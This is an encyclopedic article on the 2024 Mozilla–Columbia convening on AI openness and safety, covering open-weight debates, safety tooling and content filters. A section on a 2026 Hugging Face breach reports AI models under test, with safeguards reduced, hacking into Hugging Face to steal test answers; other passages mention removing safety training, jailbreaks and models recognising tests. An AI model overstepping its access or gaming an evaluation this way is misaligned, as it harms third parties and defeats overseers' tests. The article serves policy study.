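# The Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety (San Francisco, November 2024)

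## The San Francisco meeting and how it came about

The Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety was a one-day meeting in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to discuss how people who build products on openly available AI models can make those products safe. It was the second in a series. At the first, in February 2024, participants had discussed what "open" should mean for AI. The November meeting produced a research agenda, a map of existing safety tools and the gaps between them, and a survey of the filters that developers use to catch harmful content. The hosts presented it as preparation for the AI Action Summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025, and have since written that its results informed that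 summit.

### Open models and the letter of October 2023

A language model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in questions. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it and change it. Open source AI is a stricter term, because the Open Source Initiative's definition requires a developer to release everything others need to use, study, modify and share the system, and weights alone are not enough. For example, according to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2025), DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, under a permissive licence but did not publish the training code.

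Governments worried about open-weight models because nobody can undo their release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, close accounts, or withdraw the model. Once thousands of people have copies, the company can do none of this, and a user can retrain a copy to stop refusing dangerous requests. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 led to a public consultation on models with widely available weights. Days after the order, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

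Mozilla recalled in *ROOST*, a post from the week of the Paris summit, that governments and large AI labs at Bletchley "were proposing limits on open source AI". Mozilla was a party to that dispute and did not name any government in the post. OpenUK, a body that promotes open technology, relays a rather different account, in which "open source" was mentioned only twice at Bletchley, once by the Chinese delegation and once by the French. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless most of the argument about limits took place outside the summit's sessions.

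According to Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote*, Camille François of Columbia and Mark Surman and Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla drafted an open letter just before Bletchley, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. It ends by saying that "openness is an antidote, not a poison". The signatories conceded that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. They replied that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. This doesn't fully answer the worry about release, because open models may still add to the danger even if closed ones are dangerous too. The signatories also wanted investment in independent research, in tools that help regulators monitor large AI systems, and in lowering barriers for new companies.

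Mozilla's page gives a total of 1,821 signatures. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. They wrote that they held different, sometimes divergent views on how developers should release open source AI. Jean-Noël Barrot signed as France's digital minister. Anne Bouverot, who signed from the École Normale Supérieure, later became President Macron's special envoy for the Paris summit.

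### From defining openness to using open models safely

The first convening took place in New York on 29 February 2024. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) reports that the participants disagreed about openness. Some favoured releasing models in stages, others wanted every part of an AI system to be as open as possible, and some cared about openness only as a means to competition or civil rights. They agreed that openness concerns the whole system, from training data and hardware to the user interface. They also thought policymakers should consider marginal risk, the risk that an open system adds compared with a closed one, which partly fills the gap in the letter.

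The hosts published two summaries in May 2024, which Mozilla's *Readouts from the Columbia Convening on openness and AI* describes. The first is a technical memorandum that sets out three approaches to openness and examines each component of an AI system. The second is a policy memorandum that recommends ways governments can support openness. On 21 May, Adrien Basdevant, François, Victor Storchan and colleagues then published a longer paper, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), which presents a scheme for describing how open each component is.

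By November the hosts had moved on from defining openness. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of the second convening, treats the definition as largely clarified by that framework and the Open Source Initiative's own definition. It concentrates on developers who have already chosen an open model and need tests, filters and monitoring to go with it. Suppliers of closed models usually build some of these safeguards into their service, but developers who download a model's weights have to find and add them themselves.

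The growth of open models and politics both help explain the shift. François, Bdeir and Péran (2024) reported in the meeting's announcement, *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety*, that the number of generative AI model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had risen from 160,000 to 1.57 million in two years. Many of these uploads were variants of the same few models, so the figure overstates variety, but plenty of people were evidently building with open models whatever governments decided. On the political side, Mozilla's *Navigating the Future of Openness and AI Governance* (2025) credits the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which ran the American consultation, with stressing the benefits of open models and taking a nuanced view of their risks.

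The new question also shifted attention away from attacks by skilled, determined adversaries, which had most alarmed governments in 2023. François and colleagues left these largely for separate work and concentrated on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill.

The published lists of participants show a change of company as well. A count of the names gives these figures:

| | February 2024 | November 2024 |
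|---|---|---|
| Names on the list | 44 | 51 |
| People who appear on both lists | 15 | 15 |
| People listed under Mozilla, its ventures or its projects | 11 | 6 |
| People listed with a government post | 0 | 3 |
| Entries with "safety" in the job title or employer | 1 | 4 |

About a third of the first group came back, including François, Bdeir, Surman, Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. LeCun, several funders and investors, and Stefano Maffulli, who then ran the Open Source Initiative, did not return. Columbia IGP therefore exaggerated when it wrote in 2026 that the second convening "reunited the group". On the same page, it mistakenly placed the second meeting in the year after the first, but both took place in 2024.

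Most of the participants built, tested or studied AI systems. Staff from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, Cohere, NVIDIA and Hugging Face attended, as did people from smaller firms that sell monitoring or security testing. Academics came from Columbia, Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley, Cambridge and Montreal, among other universities. The nonprofits included the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Partnership on AI and the Collective Intelligence Project. The three people with government posts were Guillaume Avrin, France's national coordinator for AI; Robert Reich, a senior adviser at the US AI Safety Institute; and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador-at-large. Neither list includes anyone from OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the leading developers of closed models, though the discussion was partly about open alternatives to such models.

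### Six weeks, one day and a report

A working group did most of the framing before the San Francisco meeting. It spent six weeks on a 40-page background paper, which the hosts used to focus the discussion and design the day's sessions. Mozilla's summary of the meeting, *A different take on AI safety* (19 December 2024), says the group had twelve members, as do François and colleagues in the proceedings. However, the summary's participant list marks sixteen names with an asterisk to show membership. Four of the sixteen worked for companies that make or distribute models: Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face.

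The day itself, with Alix Dunn of the consultancy Computer Says Maybe as facilitator, had five tracks:

- On taxonomies of harm, the lists that sort the damage AI may do into categories, participants looked for what governments and large companies leave out when they define safety.
- On safety tooling, they mapped the software that developers can already use with open models and noted what is missing.
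- On content safety classifiers, programs that check what goes into or comes out of a model against a policy, they sketched a plan for better open source versions.
- On agentic risk, they considered AI systems that act for a user, for instance by booking travel, and the harm that such actions can cause.
- On participatory input, they discussed how the people whom an AI system affects could contribute to its design, data and testing.

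Some participants also raised military uses of AI. They argued that these are a technical problem as well as a matter for policymakers, because much is uncertain about how the systems perform and what level of safety is acceptable.

The announcement of 18 November already listed all five tracks, and the same five appear as the research priorities in the final proceedings. The participants therefore worked under headings the organisers had already set. This is normal for a one-day workshop, but it means the priorities reflect the views of the organisers and the working group more than what 51 people would have picked from scratch.

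The 2025 report has twenty authors, all from the participant list: the sixteen people with asterisks, plus Juliet Shen, Kevin Klyman, Victor Storchan and Jen Weedon. The other 31 participants are not listed as authors. The authors updated the text in April 2025 to cover new developments and posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 27 June, more than seven months after the meeting and more than four months after the Paris summit.

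### The road to Paris

The hosts described the convening as an official event on the "road to the AI Action Summit". The label alone meant fairly little, because there were around 100 such events worldwide, according to the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, and organisers joined the series by proposing one.

French involvement in the San Francisco meeting went beyond the label, though. Mozilla thanked the French government's summit team for co-sponsoring the meeting, and France's minister for AI gave the closing remarks. The hosts do not name the minister, but the French government's *AI Action Summit* (2024), a press release of 29 November, lists Clara Chappaz as Secretary of State for AI and Digital Affairs. The participants wore blue, white and red berets for their group photograph. It is unclear how much of the sponsorship was financial, since François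 and colleagues thank only Mozilla and Columbia for funding.

The date was also useful because the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links the government bodies that test advanced models, began its first meeting in San Francisco the next day. Experts had other ways to reach those officials. The Institute for Advanced Study's *US AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) records a separate consultation held to help the American institute's staff prepare for the network's meeting.

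Before the convening, François and her co-organisers promised that its conclusions would "directly shape the agenda and actions for the Summit". The 2025 report makes the weaker claim that the research agenda "informed relevant parts" of the summit. The summit's own documents do not support even that. The final statement, in the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, favours "open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks" and promises work on openness and transparency, but it does not mention the convening, Mozilla or Columbia. The press kit and the French Foreign Ministry's summary page, *AI Action Summit* (2025), do not mention them either.

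That silence is weak evidence, since diplomats rarely credit workshops in a communiqué. The timing is a better reason for doubt. More than 700 people had been meeting in the summit's five working groups since the summer of 2024, and the group on public interest AI had started in June. The convening took place less than three months before the summit, and by the time the summit began, the hosts had published only the December summary of its results. French officials may have learned about the results more directly, since Avrin attended the convening and the minister spoke there.

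The summit's press kit shares some of the convening's themes. Its section on trust, for example, calls for "open, universally accessible technical solutions" to safety problems, which is close to the tooling track's aim. This overlap proves little about who influenced whom, because several of the people in charge of the summit had sided with the convening's hosts well before November. Bouverot and Barrot had signed the 2023 letter, and Martin Tisné, the envoy for public interest AI, had attended the first convening. France also had commercial reasons to like openness, and the press kit praises Mistral and Hugging Face as part of a "unique open source ecosystem".

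Outside accounts support the idea of a general shift towards openness but do not trace it to the San Francisco meeting. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*, by a member of the summit's steering committee, says that France decided to move from the safety focus of earlier summits to open innovation, sustainability and international inclusion, with advice from a broad range of groups. OpenUK found open source "a universal theme across the summit" and included Mozilla's convening among the reports that preceded the summit. But OpenUK discussed the convening as a contribution to the debate over what openness means, the subject of the first meeting, and noted that there was hardly any such debate in Paris.

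In December 2024, Mozilla and Columbia held another workshop at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, with the school and the Fondation Abeona as partners. It was also an official event leading up to the summit. Participants complained that safety tools were hard to get or expensive, and some suggested presenting openness to policymakers as a way to achieve public interest AI, which was already one of the summit's tracks.

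The best-supported claim of influence is narrower and concerns ROOST, a nonprofit launched at the summit to build open source safety software. Mozilla wrote that the San Francisco meeting "helped shape some of the priorities" of ROOST. Mozilla had given a seed grant to the Columbia research that grew into ROOST, and Juliet Shen, who attended the convening as a Columbia product lead, was affiliated with ROOST by the time the 2025 report came out.

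## Openness and safety: what the terms meant and how the argument runs

The San Francisco participants used the first convening's account of openness and a broad definition of safety. Whether openness makes AI safer depends a good deal on how the two terms are defined and on who is trying to do harm.

### What can be open

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, the paper from the first convening, divides a model into data, code and weights. A developer can publish or withhold parts of each. The data include the text a model first learns from and the examples developers later use to tune and test it. The code includes programs for cleaning the data, training the model and running it. The weights come in several versions because developers save copies partway through training.

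A model needs other components before anyone can use it as a product. It runs on chips, drivers and software libraries, and the product adds a user interface, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and records of how people use it. The participants called all of this together a system and attached three attributes to its components: licences, documentation and safeguards. One company might publish its weights under a permissive licence and keep its training data secret, while another publishes everything but forbids commercial use. The framework deliberately includes no list of requirements for calling something open. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, published a version of the framework in 2026.

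The older idea of source code was little help in defining openness, because language models have no exact equivalent. Programmers change ordinary software by editing its source code. Training data shape a language model, but developers usually modify the model by adjusting its weights. If a document in the training data turns out to be fraudulent, there is no simple way to remove its influence without retraining the model.

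Earlier writers had judged openness as a gradient from less to more open, as a score such as seven out of ten, or as a plain yes or no. The Open Source Initiative takes the yes-or-no approach. Under its definition, more of one freedom can't make up for the lack of another, such as the freedom to modify a system. A firm line also makes it harder for companies to market restricted models, such as Meta's Llama, as open source. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, that people typically don't count Llama as open source because it comes with restrictive licence conditions and without its training code. On a gradient, it would still be far more open than a model that customers can only reach over the internet.

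The gradient is more useful for questions of safety because releasing different parts of a model brings different risks and benefits. For example, public weights let anyone retrain a model, and public data let outsiders check what went into it. François and colleagues therefore used "open" in the 2025 report for systems built on models of varying openness, including models with only their weights public.

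### What counts as safe

François and colleagues define a safe system as one whose behavior does not harm people or the environment. AI researchers have often meant something narrower, such as preventing accidents or steering a system towards chosen values. The 2025 report also separates safety from security, which concerns deliberate misuse. It defines safety relative to a particular use, since a level of error that is tolerable in a classroom may be unacceptable in a hospital.

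The report's main example is car safety. Safety standards can focus on the driver, or they can also cover small children and passengers with disabilities, or even pedestrians. These aims sometimes conflict, because a large vehicle may appeal to buyers but endanger everyone else on the road. It isn't even obvious whether air pollution is a car safety issue. Calling an AI system safe involves the same kind of choice about whose injuries count, and people often make that choice without noticing.

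François and colleagues think this choice has been made badly in existing taxonomies of harm. They suspect the lists overrepresent developers' views, and they complain that discussions of AI safety concentrate on users and on people who see a system's output. A person whose benefits depend on a means-testing algorithm may never use the system, and the same goes for people who live near a data centre and most of those whom the police monitor with AI.

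Military use is another omission. Several AI companies have offered their models for national security work, and François and colleagues argue that nobody has shown these models to be fit for intelligence gathering or targeting. They cite error-prone Israeli targeting systems in Gaza as a precedent, but concede that those systems are not foundation models (the kind of large general-purpose models the convening discussed), so this is an argument by analogy.

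A third gap is premature deployment, where an organisation relies on a system that isn't ready. Examples include faulty translations at borders and transcription software that invented medical treatments in patients' records. Such failures can happen without an attacker, and a filter that looks for hateful or violent text would not catch an invented treatment.

The critique is persuasive, but François and colleagues don't act on most of it in their 2025 report. They chose which tools to map using existing taxonomies, with headings such as child safety, harmful content, bias and privacy, and left premature deployment and wider social effects for further research. They also included simple jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, although these count as security under their own definition. These choices are sensible for people who want to help developers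 now, but they mean that the report's practical case for openness covers much less than safety defined as the absence of harm to people or the environment.

### Four premises

François and colleagues don't set out a formal argument that openness helps safety, but their case has four premises:

- Outsiders can inspect open models, so they can find and study flaws.
- Developers who run open models control their own safeguards.
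- Open security tools have helped defenders more than attackers, and open AI is likely to do the same.
- Safety belongs to the whole system more than to the model, so developers can build safe products around open models.

One advantage of open weights is that researchers can study what happens inside a model, which customers of a closed service usually can't do. François and colleagues mention Gemma Scope, a set of tools for breaking down the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 models into features that people can interpret. Even partial access helps, because some standard measures of a classifier's accuracy require the probabilities behind its answers. François and colleagues found that several commercial services did not supply these probabilities.

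Bengio and colleagues agree that open release makes it more likely that someone will notice a flaw, but say this is not guaranteed. Once a flaw is found, the supplier of a closed model can fix it for every customer at once, while the developer of an open one can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Attackers can also inspect open weights, and may use what they learn against similar closed models. A developer can allow inspection without public release by giving auditors full access to a model before anyone else gets it, though the developer then chooses the auditors.

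Control over safeguards mostly benefits competent developers. A company that runs its own copy of a model can choose its filters, and no supplier can change the model without warning, but the company also has to do the safety work itself. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, describes how developers can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, sometimes just by retraining it on ordinary, harmless data. A small company that adapts an open model to legal drafting could therefore make the model less safe without knowing it.

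The premise about security tools has the weakest support in the 2025 report. It rests on a quotation from a 2024 post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency about a "general consensus" among security specialists that open tools do more good than harm. This is the informed opinion of experienced people, but it isn't a measurement. It is also unclear how far the lesson applies to AI models. When a security tool reveals a flaw in a program, the maker can often issue a patch within days or weeks. The human immune system can't be patched that way, so the precedent applies poorly to a model that helps someone design a pathogen.

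The claim that safety is a property of the system is well founded for ordinary products. A model asked to write an urgent email from a bank has no way to verify that the person works there. The surrounding system may have that information because it can check accounts, and it can also limit what people send and keep records. That is why François and colleagues strongly emphasize filters, testing and monitoring, and why a developer can reasonably start from an imperfect model.

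But the same premise creates a problem when the user is hostile. A criminal who downloads the weights doesn't get the developer's accounts, filters or monitoring, and has no reason to build replacements. Tse and colleagues conclude that safety training is then the only one of the developer's protections that still applies. The more a model's safety depends on the surrounding system, the less protection remains when a criminal downloads it.

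### Released weights and marginal risk

Safety training has not held up very well so far. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid it. Other researchers have tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge, but retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated some of the best methods.

Bengio and colleagues report that keeping dangerous material out of the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences that developers add afterwards, though the model may lose some useful abilities. It also doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing information later, for instance by connecting the model to a library of documents. OpenAI used some of these methods for gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025, and reported that even versions it had retrained for harmful uses stayed below its thresholds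 for high capability. Progress is therefore possible, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the ultimate effectiveness of such safeguards as unknown.

A failed safeguard matters more in an open model because the developer can't take the model back. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can keep a copy or find one elsewhere.

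Defenders of openness usually reply by pointing to marginal risk, as the participants in the first convening did. If people can get the same dangerous information from a search engine or a poorly guarded closed model, withholding the weights does little to prevent misuse. This is a good reply to anyone who blames openness for every possible misuse of an open model. It also gives policymakers a way to leave most open models alone. Tse and colleagues suggest light checks for models well below the frontier, but outside audits and the most intensive testing for any open model that overtakes the best closed ones.

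The reply has two weaknesses. First, Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available. Second, Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of acceptable increases in risk can add up to a large one. If ten releases in a row each raised some risk by 5 per cent, that risk would rise by about 63 per cent in total. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so it gets easier over time to argue that attackers already have something similar.

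Sayash Kapoor, who attended both convenings, helped write Bengio and colleagues' assessment, which is more cautious than the 2025 report. The assessment says that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous". Tse and colleagues cite this judgement without the qualification, in a document about the most capable open models. The omission is a significant error because the dispute is about models that may be dangerous.

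François and colleagues largely avoid the dispute by leaving out highly capable attackers and advanced attacks, such as planting hidden behaviour in a model. They are open about this, and most developers do need help with everyday failures first. But the unskilled attackers they do cover can rely on the work of skilled ones. Few people can remove the safeguards from the largest open models themselves, because running and retraining those models takes expertise and a lot of computing power. Tse and colleagues point out, however, that a skilled team can do it once and publish the altered model for anyone able to run it.

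The 2025 report makes a reasonable case that a developer who has already chosen an open model can build a safer product with open tools and outside scrutiny. But it can't show that releasing a very capable model makes the world safer on balance, because its analysis leaves out the people most likely to use such a model to do serious harm. The abstract's statement that openness "can enhance safety" is defensible if "can" means "in some cases".

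### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 Hugging Face dealt with an attack by an AI agent, which took many thousands of actions over a weekend and reached some internal data and credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on the company's own machines, which kept the attack data inside its systems. With the model's help, they went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days.

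At that point Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attacker was a combination of its own models, including an unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with safeguards reduced, and the models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

The incident is good evidence for the premise about control. Hugging Face had urgent, legitimate work that closed models refused to do, and an open model did it without exposing sensitive data. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) sees it as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting defenders. The incident also shows that keeping weights private does not guarantee safety, because the models that did the damage were closed.

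The case is much weaker evidence on whether open models help defenders more than attackers. The attack didn't involve an open model, so we can't learn from it how often criminals use them, and a criminal could have downloaded GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did. It is also a single incident, and the victim's business depends on open models. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

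The refusals also resulted from policy, which providers can change without publishing any weights. OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models. Having that access before the attack would probably have helped. A defender outside such a programme would still need a model of its own, and Hugging Face advises companies to have one ready.

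OpenAI states in a later technical report that the safeguards around its commercial products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the system around the model determined whether it was dangerous or manageable, as François and colleagues would expect. But OpenAI's testers had switched those safeguards off, and anyone who downloads an open model can also run it without such safeguards.

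Z.AI was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues report that it cited the risk of misuse and let vetted security partners test the model first. It then offered wider access through its own service and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This approach keeps some of the benefits of outside scrutiny while the developer can still change its mind, which it can't do once the weights are published.

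### The 2026 open letter and the shrinking gap

On 24 July 2026, three days after OpenAI's disclosure, a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Mozilla, Hugging Face, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the campaign to the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, so the breach was not the main cause. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models.

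Like the October 2023 letter, this one concedes that open models carry risks but argues that openness may still be a route to safety. It is more specific about the risks, acknowledging that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that altered versions are hard to trace. It also puts more emphasis on defence. The signatories argue that attackers now use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

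Anthropic did not sign. In *Our position on open-weights models*, published three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban and agreed that open weights help competition and give customers control. He disputed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. His main counterexample was biology, where a capable model might let someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to determine how much risk each poses.

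Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories host open models, build on them or sell the chips they run on. Amodei is right that success in cybersecurity doesn't show that defenders will have the advantage everywhere. But his remedy of testing models is less decisive than it sounds. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and tests of an open model also have to cover the ways skilled people could modify it.

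The argument has become more pressing as open models have gained on closed ones. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that the gap had narrowed, with the best closed models less than a year ahead. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites studies from 2024 and 2025 that put the lag at six to twelve months, but they predate Kimi K3. In his July reply, Amodei wrote that Chinese companies can get within a few months of the American frontier by training their models on the output of other models, and that many of the companies doing this publish their weights. His estimate is only a rough guide to the current gap because it comes from a rival.

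A smaller gap makes open models more useful to defenders like Hugging Face. It also means that a dangerous ability which first appears in a closed model, where the supplier can watch for misuse, will sooner reach an open model that nobody can monitor. Six months may be long enough to find and patch many flaws in important software, but if Amodei is right about biology, it is far too short to prepare for an engineered virus.

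## Safety tools and content filters for open models

Developers who build on open models have to assemble the safeguards that closed services usually include, such as filters and software that rewrites risky prompts. François and colleagues found that the supply of safety tools was growing fast, but many tools duplicated each other and few worked together, so developers spent time and money integrating them. Developers have to keep doing this work because new uses bring new failures, and laws on child abuse images, copyright and AI may require them to control what goes into and comes out of a system.

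### A map of tools and gaps

The convening's map of tools sets five kinds of risk against five stages of a developer's work. It starts after a model's basic training and leaves out general methods for teaching a model to behave well, such as training on human feedback. In condensed form it looks like this:

| | Data for tuning and testing | Tuning | Filtering | Evaluation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
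| Child safety | Three English datasets, one closed | Nothing listed | Mostly matching of known images | No open benchmark of its own | Watermarks, deepfake detection |
| Harmful content | Many datasets, with clashing categories | Two research methods | Several filters, mostly for English chat | Many benchmarks, little standardisation | One text watermark |
| Bias | Four datasets | Nothing listed | Nothing listed | Two tools | Nothing listed |
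| Privacy | Several datasets, some for academic use only | Tools for private training and for finding personal data | Many tools that remove personal data | No common benchmark | A vulnerability tracker |
| Attacks on the model | Jailbreak prompts, almost all English | Mostly research prototypes | Several detectors of malicious prompts | Several benchmarks | A vulnerability tracker |

The map shows which tools existed but not how well they worked. This is a limitation because François and colleagues cite research on a similar OECD catalogue in which many tools relied on faulty or discredited measures.

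Bias is the emptiest row in the map, yet it is the only row with no entry on gaps. It lists datasets that can reveal bias, including one with 1,508 examples of stereotypes about race, religion, age and other traits. But it has nothing for correcting a biased model or catching a biased answer in use.

Developers concerned about harmful content have plenty of datasets, but each categorizes harms differently, so combining two means relabeling the examples, which can be expensive. Most of the benchmarks test a single question and answer rather than the conversations real users have. Many privacy programs remove names or card numbers from text, but there is no shared way to compare them. Developers can install a filter against jailbreaks, but François and colleagues found few robust ways to train the model itself to resist them.

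### The child safety row

Child safety is the clearest example of one gap causing another. Possessing or sharing child sexual abuse material is illegal in many countries, so researchers can't share test sets of it as they would with insults or bomb-making instructions. The law also lacks clear protection for people who handle the material to build defences.

One of the three datasets on the map is a list of prompts and settings known to produce abuse images. Thorn, a child protection nonprofit, controls it and approves each user. The other two contain chats by sexual predators, which can help a filter recognise grooming. All three are only in English. The map lists nothing for tuning, and François and colleagues also found a gap in the research literature.

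Filtering relies mainly on hash matching. A program turns each image into a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified. Some fingerprints still match after someone resizes or compresses the image. New images have no match, so this method misses new photographs and anything new that an image generator might create. Developers also need permission to use some of the tools, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which were designed for social media. One listed filter, for a shared image-generation service called AI Horde, examines the content of images instead.

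For evaluation, developers had a general safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, but no open benchmark for child safety, largely because the data for one was missing. Without such a benchmark, developers have little basis for choosing between filters. Thorn keeps a closed list of models known to generate abuse images. For monitoring, developers had watermarks and deepfake detectors, which may help someone trace an image after it has spread.

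### How content filters work

Content safety filters, also called classifiers, work at two points. An input filter checks the user's message against the developer's policy and may block it before the model answers. An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it.

Both of these work online, while the system is live, and have to be fast. Developers also use filters offline to clean training data, collect difficult prompts for tests, or search old logs for failures. Speed matters less offline, so François and colleagues suggest using a small filter in production and a larger one offline. If a developer used the same filter for both, the offline check would miss the same things as the live one.

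They compare three types:

- A safeguard LLM is a language model that its developer has trained to judge content against a policy. Meta's Llama Guard is an example.
- A programmable guardrail is software around a model that lets a developer write rules, for instance to keep it off certain topics or make it answer in a fixed format. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is an example.
- A non-LLM machine-learning guardrail uses a smaller statistical model or a simple measure, such as how uncertain the main model was about its own words.

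These names follow the report's main comparison table. Its appendix swaps the first two, evidently by mistake, and so describes Llama Guard as a programmable guardrail.

### Choosing a threshold

Many filters give each message a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the system blocks the message. In an invented example, users send a million messages, of which 10,000 are harmful. With a low threshold, the filter catches 90 per cent of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. Raising the threshold reduces these rates to 75 per cent and 0.5 per cent.

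| | Low threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages stopped | 9,000 | 7,500 |
| Harmful messages missed | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Harmless messages stopped | 19,800 | 4,950 |
| Recall | 90% | 75% |
| Precision | 31% | 60% |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. At the low threshold, the filter blocks only one harmless message in fifty, but more than two thirds of the messages it blocks are harmless because harmless messages are far more common than harmful ones.

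Raising the threshold avoids blocking 14,850 harmless messages but lets through another 1,500 harmful ones, a ratio of roughly ten to one. That may be acceptable for an office assistant that occasionally lets through an insult, but it looks much worse if the harmful messages are instructions for suicide. Blocking can also do harm, because a stock refusal can hurt someone asking for help in a crisis.

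Researchers often combine the two measures into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). In the example, the low threshold gives an F1 of 46 per cent. If a researcher tested the same filter on a set in which half the messages were harmful, its precision would be 98 per cent and its F1 94 per cent. Good scores on a benchmark with a high share of harmful messages are therefore a poor guide to how many innocent users a live filter will wrongly flag.

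### The filters available to the convening

The comparison table lists 20 filters: 15 safeguard LLMs, four programmable guardrails and one non-LLM guardrail. They are somewhat less varied than they appear, because four are versions of Llama Guard 3 and three are sizes of Google's ShieldGemma. Thirteen filters are English only, one accepts images, two explain their decisions and 13 allow some customisation. The table mostly refers readers to each filter's own documentation for information on accuracy, so a developer can't use it to find out which filter works best.

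Filters can treat the languages they support unequally. Google's Perspective API, a free service that rates how toxic a comment is, covers 18 languages. François and colleagues cite Gianluca Nogara and colleagues, who found in 2023 that the API rated German as more toxic than other languages. Early versions also gave higher toxicity scores to comments containing words such as "Muslim" or "gay", because those words appeared often in abusive training examples. A developer would find such errors only by testing each language and group separately.

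Results also vary widely between benchmarks. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, compared older filters and found that Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 98 per cent on one set of English prompts and 51 per cent on another. Its average over seven sets was lower than that of its predecessor, Llama Guard 3. Scores probably vary partly because benchmarks use different labelling policies, so a filter that follows one policy will look inaccurate under another.

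### Five wishes and the filters of 2025 and 2026

François and colleagues want a practical guide to using filters, and they want future filters to cover more media and languages, give developers more control, and explain why they block something. Newer open filters have made the most progress on developer control.

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify content according to any policy a developer supplies. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with the older method, in which a filter is trained on thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy itself. A developer who changes the policy then has to retrain the filter. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a gaming forum can write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and revise it without retraining the model. But OpenAI concedes that a filter trained on tens of thousands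 of good examples can still be more accurate, and that its models are slow and expensive to run on all content. In its own products, it often runs small, fast filters first to select content for closer review.

Mistral, which had a member in the convening's working group, took a cheaper approach. Its filter of July 2026, described in *Shieldstral* (2026), has 3 billion parameters and treats every policy as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" If *y* and *n* are the model's raw scores for answering yes and no, the final score is

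*s* = exp(*y*) ÷ (exp(*y*) + exp(*n*)).

When *y* is 2 points higher than *n*, for example, *s* is 0.88. Developers can change the standard threshold of 0.5, with the trade-off described above. During training, Mistral paired the same text with different questions. For a message urging someone to burn down a house, the correct answer was yes for violence and no for a closely related category, so the model had to learn the difference between the questions rather than just detect unpleasant text.

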